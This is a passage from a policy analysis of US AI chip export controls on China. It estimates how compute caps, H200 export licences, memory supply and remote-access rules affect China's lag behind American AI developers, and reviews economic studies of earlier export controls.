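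Barnett then imagined a cap on compute and counted the innovations that researchers could have developed under it. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36, and so would a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware. Chinese developers have hundreds of thousands of times more compute than eight H100s provide, so on this evidence the controls would have prevented few of these innovations if each is considered separately.

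The study counts only the experiments that researchers reported. If nine ideas fail for each one that works, finding the one that works takes the compute used to test all ten. Barnett acknowledges this and calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers actually used, but not on what they would have needed had they been more careful. He also left out the larger tests that developers run before trusting a new method in an expensive model. The sample contains no work from closed laboratories and none on post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has occurred.

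Counting innovations also treats them all as equally useful. The half that a cap would allow could account for most of the gain or very little of it. Because later work builds on earlier work, losing one early discovery could delay several others that take little compute by themselves. But researchers with fewer chips would have looked for ways to test their ideas with less compute, and might still have made some of the discoveries above the cap in a smaller form.

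Discoveries are also taking more compute. Among innovations that took substantial compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold each year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, more than the 757 that a foreign data center may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Large Chinese developers have far more compute than that in total, but the universities and start-ups that produced many of the older ideas may not.

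### Experiments and users

Developers short of chips can give a final training run priority, so the shortage falls on their other work, starting with experiments. Suppose a research team wants to run 100 experiments, each taking 500 chips for a week. With 7,000 chips it can run 14 at once and finish in eight weeks. With 1,000 chips it can run two at once and needs 50 weeks. The team could drop the least promising experiments or run smaller ones, but small tests don't always predict what happens in a large model.

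A shortage of chips for experiments probably weakens a team's ability to lead more than its ability to follow. A follower can skip experiments whose answers rivals have already published or revealed through their products, but a team trying to find something new cannot. If so, benchmarks of Chinese models would look reassuring to Beijing as long as there were more advanced American models to follow.

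Serving users takes even more chips than training, and it continues for as long as the service runs. If a hypothetical service had 10 million users whose agents each processed a million tokens a day, and each chip handled 1,000 tokens a second, it would need about 116,000 chips running day and night. That is more than 50 times the number that trained V3. Agents use tokens quickly, and a single attempt at UK AISI's network simulation could use up to 100 million. Worldwide demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI, so a country with a small share of the chips should face a shortage early.

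DeepSeek's low prices are some evidence against a severe chip shortage in China, since a company that cannot serve all its customers would normally charge more. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro at advertised prices, against about $85 with Opus 4.5. But low prices can also come from an efficient design, or from selling below cost to win customers, even when chips are scarce.

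Open release also reduces the compute a developer needs to serve its models. When DeepSeek or Z.ai publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own hardware. CAISI tested V4 Pro on rented H200s and B200s, which no Chinese company could have bought without a licence while V4 Pro was in development. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. Much of that use runs on chips outside China, so a Chinese model can spread abroad even if its developer lacks the capacity to serve it. But the developer gives up much of the income. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they have less to spend on compute even when someone is willing to sell it.

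Users inside China have fewer ways around a shortage, because companies and ministries that must keep their data in the country need chips there. The first signs of tighter supply have come from a developer, Zhipu. By late November 2026 it had pushed back its release schedule because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. The delay came within weeks of the American rule on remote access, while data centers elsewhere in Asia had idle capacity. Some of Zhipu's rivals have not reported the same trouble, and the report doesn't establish whether the company lacked chips for training, for experiments or for its growing number of customers.

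## How much of the gap the export controls explain

American developers have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, and their best models are some months ahead. Part of that lead would probably exist if Washington had never restricted a chip. To measure what the controls have done, analysts need a counterfactual, the world as it would have been without the policy:

effect of the controls = gap observed − gap without the controls

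Nobody can observe the last term, so analysts have to estimate it from assumptions. Reasonable assumptions can differ enough to make the estimated effect either large or close to zero.

### Two versions of a world without controls

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese buyers had kept 22% of the world's AI compute, and every other country's share had shrunk in proportion, the American share would be about 62% and the ratio would be 2.8. The lag formula then gives a lag of 4.6 months instead of 8.6 if new methods reach both countries at once, or 7.7 instead of 14.5 if they don't. By this estimate, the controls explain a little under half of the lag.

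McGuire reported in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in data centers as their Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies would have bought chips in proportion to their data center spending, the ratio without controls would be about 7, the same as the observed ratio, and the controls would explain none of the lag.

One weakness of the 22% figure is that Nvidia's old revenue share included gaming cards and came from the years before American companies began spending heavily on AI. The controls may also be the reason Chinese companies spend so little, which weakens the spending figure.

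### Money or chips

McGuire calls the lack of chips the primary explanation for Chinese companies' low spending, since a company has little reason to build a data center it can't fill. But Chinese companies also earn less. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would limit their purchases under any American policy. The two explanations overlap, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers also earns less. Tencent said in 2025 that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business, because it kept its AI chips for its own use instead of renting them out, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*.

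Tencent's later accounts suggest that it had money to spend. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 527% from a year earlier. Over nine months it spent about 166 billion yuan, more than twice what it spent in all of 2025. Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60% in the same quarter. Spending at both companies has grown, although Goldman Sachs had projected that spending by the large Chinese cloud companies would largely stagnate through 2027.

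Tencent's sudden increase supports McGuire's view that chips, more than cash, had limited its spending. The increase also came while the controls were in force, so they had not limited spending permanently. The totals don't show how much went on Chinese chips, foreign data centers or higher prices. Tencent is also a very profitable games company, while a start-up such as Moonshot AI may be short of money.

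### An earlier lead and Beijing's refusals

The United States was already ahead in 2023, the first year of Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models. The controls can explain little of that early lead, because OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of the first rules and Nvidia could still sell the H800 to China until October 2023. American developers had started earlier and had more money.

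The measured lag has averaged about seven months since 2023, and most estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine. It has not clearly grown, although Washington has tightened the chip rules several times. The controls may have had little effect on the best models so far, or they may have kept Chinese developers from closing the gap. The lag data can't distinguish between these explanations, since either would produce a roughly steady lag.

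Part of today's shortage comes from Beijing's refusal of chips that Chinese companies have ordered. Washington had approved H200 sales, and the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong equal about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to Chinese users. The controls may still be partly responsible for the refusal. Chinese officials wanted self-reliance long before 2022, but they might not have pursued it in a way that hurts their own companies if Washington had never shown that it could cut off the supply.

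### The H200 scenarios

After Washington decided to license the H200 for export to China, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calculated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that the January 2026 rule, which limits exports to half of American sales, would allow about 890,000 chips. It concluded that these would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline, and its inference capacity by even more because the H200 has fast memory.

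An H200 counts as one H100e, so the percentage implies a baseline of less than 360,000 H100e. This baseline appears to be one year's supply of new chips, since Chinese users already have about 2.8 million H100e by ChinaTalk's count. It is also less than half of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI now expects Huawei alone to produce in 2026. The same exports would equal about 100% of Huawei's expected output and about 31% of the chips Chinese users already have.

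Comparisons of American and Chinese output have the same problem. By Epoch AI's forecasts, Nvidia will produce 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. Adding 890,000 H200s to the Chinese side would halve that ratio to 13, but it would increase China's total compute by only a third.

Before the US government set its limit, McGuire considered a larger sale of three million H200s in 2026. He estimated that this would give China more compute in one year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The table adds each quantity to ChinaTalk's total of 2.84 million H100e and applies the lag formula. The lower number of months applies if methods spread immediately, and the higher number applies if they don't.

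| H200s reaching Chinese users | Added to China's compute | Cut in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario, 3 million | 106% | 3.2 to 5.4 months |
| IAPS's estimate of the cap, 890,000 | 31% | 1.2 to 2.0 months |
| Chips reported in Hong Kong, 600,000 | 21% | 0.8 to 1.4 months |
| Sales in the quarter to October 2026, about 89,000 | 3% | 0.1 to 0.2 months |

These reductions assume that Chinese companies would divide the new chips among training, experiments and serving users as they do now. IAPS and McGuire worry more that the chips could be concentrated in a few companies. McGuire calculated that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could each receive 750,000 of the three million chips in his calculation, and that one company could use its share to build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating. IAPS found that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as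 much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 had in March 2026. A laboratory with that many chips could shorten its lag by much more than the table shows.

Such an advantage would not last long without further deliveries. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's site at Horinger imply that Colossus 2 had reached about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by the autumn, roughly four times the number in the IAPS comparison.

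IAPS also estimated that DeepSeek could theoretically serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, or 8,000 users per chip. That is possible only with light use, such as an occasional question to a chatbot. If each user had an agent processing a million tokens a day, a chip handling 1,000 tokens a second could serve only about 86 of them. China's need for inference chips could therefore vary nearly a hundredfold depending on how people use AI.

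### What became of the H200s

Few of these chips reached China. Chinese companies were offered H200s at around $27,000 each. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would amount to about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the number IAPS expected the rule to allow. *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report published by Republic World, supports that estimate, reporting that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in the months before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

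The forecasts of what large H200 sales would do for Chinese AI therefore remain untested. They all wrongly assumed that American licences would largely determine how many chips China received.

McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips. Washington then approved the much better H200, and Beijing still restricted imports. The simpler explanation is that Chinese officials value a protected market for Huawei more than they value the compute, though they may be holding out for Blackwells. Chinese companies seem to disagree, since they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. Those orders are stronger evidence that China is short of chips than the government's refusals are that it has enough.

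### Chips that American buyers would lose

The table assumes that American supply stays unchanged, which is doubtful during a worldwide shortage. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), examines whether each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American buyers. BIS requires exporters to certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally advanced chips for American customers.

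The H200 and the newer B200 use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory, in stacks of eight layers. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight. If memory makers can't produce any more,

100,000 H200s × 6 stacks ÷ 8 stacks = 75,000 B200s delayed

Each B200 has a TPP of 36,000, compared with 15,832 for the H200, so American buyers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as Chinese buyers gained. If all 890,000 chips in the IAPS scenario were newly made, making them could delay B200s worth about 1.5 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the compute in the United States. That would shorten China's lag by another 0.5 to 0.8 months.

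IFP presents the 75,000 as a maximum. Memory makers can expand, although slowly, and Nvidia might outbid other companies for extra factory capacity. The loss could then fall on another chip designer or on people buying phones.

The argument doesn't clearly apply to H200s that had already been made. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 of them in stock in late 2025, and recorded sales of H100s and H200s had dropped from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Yet the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour over 2025, probably because customers choose Blackwells when they buy new chips but still run every older chip they have. IFP accordingly found only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock would deprive American buyers, and recommended that BIS demand private order and price data from Nvidia.

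Nvidia's behavior in early 2026 supports the argument about new production. It made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March, then reportedly moved that manufacturing capacity to its next generation of chips for American customers while it waited for Beijing's permission to deliver. By IFP's arithmetic, making those H200s could have delayed up to 187,500 B200s. That delay would have occurred when the factories used the memory, whether or not the H200s later reached China. Any newly made H200s still in Hong Kong have reduced the supply for American buyers without helping Chinese ones.

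### Purchases and prices after the rules changed

Comparing purchases before and after a change in the rules avoids some of these assumptions. In the year before October 2023, Chinese customers bought 237,000 A800s and H800s, equal to 155,000 H100e. After the rule changed, they bought about 1.5 million H20s, nearly all in the year and a half before the licence requirement of April 2025. Those equal 224,000 H100e, or about 150,000 a year. They were buying about four times as many chips a year, with about the same combined arithmetic speed.

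The world's stock of compute was more than doubling every year over the same period, so a flat supply was a large relative loss. The 2023 rule probably caused most of that loss, since Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within its limit. Smuggling, renting compute and the H20's fast memory made up for some of the loss.

Prices could also reveal a shortage, because buyers usually pay more for something scarce. The reported $27,000 for an H200 in China was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American online sellers were asking, but this is weak evidence about Chinese demand because Nvidia had a large unsold stock and big American customers often negotiate undisclosed discounts. The premium that smugglers charge is better evidence, because buyers probably wouldn't pay it if Chinese chips met their needs.

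### What Chinese executives say about shortage

The November 2026 rule on remote access prompted unusually specific statements from Chinese companies. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said he saw no impact on the cloud business because it mainly runs inference, which now needs a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected the next version of its Hunyuan model to take longer to train. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* quotes him as saying that all Chinese companies now had less advanced compute, regardless of when they began leasing or building capacity abroad.

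Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect products and services in 2027. According to Ganglani, he suggested that cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45% and recover to 50% or more by 2028, when he expects Alibaba to be making far more of its own chips. Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue had just grown by 53%. If growth slowed to Wu's range for a year, revenue would be 5% to 15% lower than if growth had stayed at 53%. Some of that slowdown might have happened without the rule.

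These executives all have reasons to slant their remarks, since they want to reassure shareholders, persuade Washington that the rules are pointless or harmful, and please a Chinese government that promotes domestic chips. Wu's warning about growth deserves more weight than his claim that Alibaba's own chips can already train very large models, because the warning could hurt Alibaba's share price. Tencent's admission about training is credible for the same reason.

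The size of the loss depends on how many licences BIS grants. CNA cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If Chinese developers lost all of that compute and replaced none of it, their lag would grow by 1.8 to 3 months under the formula.

### Studies of firms

Economists have measured how earlier controls affected companies, using better comparison groups than anyone has for AI models. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They compared each supplier with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

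The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the rules required, but the controls also reduced trade that they didn't prohibit. The suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that unlisted customers would resell goods to listed companies, or might be listed next.

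The suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. Their share prices fell about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, though investors may have overreacted. The listed Chinese companies, meanwhile, found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from companies in other countries.

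Those replacements don't seem to have been enough. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used financial records of public and private companies from 2012 to 2024 and found that being put on the Entity List reduced a Chinese company's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and its employment by 33%. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the companies shrank but generally survived. Albertson and colleagues could not observe whether listed companies moved business into new, unlisted ones, so some of the lost revenue may have gone to those companies.

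Controls can also lead companies to innovate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. BIS had proposed covering 77 product categories but dropped 18, so Liu and colleagues compared companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported the dropped ones. The first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and from the whole world by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the American supply. These companies' spending on research and development rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled.

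Liu and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence that denying exports encourages Chinese innovation than anecdotes about Huawei are. It is imperfect, because BIS dropped products partly because they were less useful to the military or easier to buy elsewhere, though other methods of matching companies gave similar results. A company can also double its patents and still be unable to make the part it used to import, which is roughly the situation of Chinese memory makers with high-bandwidth memory.

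None of these economists measured AI models, and most of the controls they studied came before the rules on AI chips. Their findings suggest that Chinese companies lose a good deal at first, then replace part of what they lost and spend more on research. While chips are scarce, Nvidia may not suffer the losses that the American suppliers in these studies did.

### If advanced AI is near

People who favor strict controls often expect AI to surpass humans at nearly all mental work within years. Jake Sullivan, whose 2022 speech framed the policy, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that such a technology would be hard to imitate quickly, and they would tighten every layer of the chip supply chain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), which disagrees with them, explains the reasoning that delaying China by even a few years would let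 American companies reach this level first and might give the United States a permanent economic and military advantage.

The timing helps their case, because the controls restrict China most in the period when they expect the decisive advances. Chinese factories will probably remain very short of high-bandwidth memory for the next two or three years and less so by 2030. But even under generous assumptions, the controls account for a delay of about four to seven months, not a few years, which weakens their case. A lead of months is decisive only if the leader can quickly turn it into something a follower can't copy. The reasoning methods OpenAI introduced in 2024 spread to Chinese laboratories within months. If Chinese developers keep matching each new American capability that soon while the gap in compute widens, the claim that advanced AI will be hard to imitate will look wrong.

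### If it is not

Brookings concluded in February 2026 that the administration was right to loosen the controls, because progress from larger models seemed to have stalled. If models are becoming interchangeable and competing on price, a short lead is worth little. Strict controls would then mainly exclude American companies from the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

Later evidence has weakened the premise. On Epoch AI's index, the best models kept improving by about 14 points a year through September 2026. Brookings also cited Zhipu's GLM-5, which it said relied entirely on Chinese chips, but by November Zhipu was delaying releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Loosening the controls did not restore the Chinese market, because Beijing restricted imports.

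*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a complete break with China in semiconductors. Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion of that, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain $62 billion. A complete break would affect far more trade than the AI chip controls do, so the $77 billion is an upper limit on the controls' cost. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found no impact of recent controls on innovation. The argument that the controls cost too much would be much stronger if demand for AI chips outside China fell and American designers cut their research.

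### If China cannot be stopped

Chatham House expects developers to get around any single point of control. It would add other layers, including limits on who can query advanced models and checks, such as the November rule, on who rents computing time. Restricting queries would make distillation harder but would not affect Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* takes the more moderate view that the chip controls will delay the other side's technological progress without preventing it, as Cold War export controls did. The United States and its allies coordinated those Cold War controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Supporters of strict chip controls could accept this view, since they want the delay.

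The claim that controls will always be circumvented would be weakened if Chinese companies lost their rented chips in 2027 and could not replace them at a bearable price. Shortages at Tencent and Zhipu already suggest that getting around the rules is slow and incomplete. A longer Chinese lag would be harder to interpret. Losing a third of China's compute should add no more than about three months to the lag, which has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, so one late or disappointing Chinese model would be very weak evidence.
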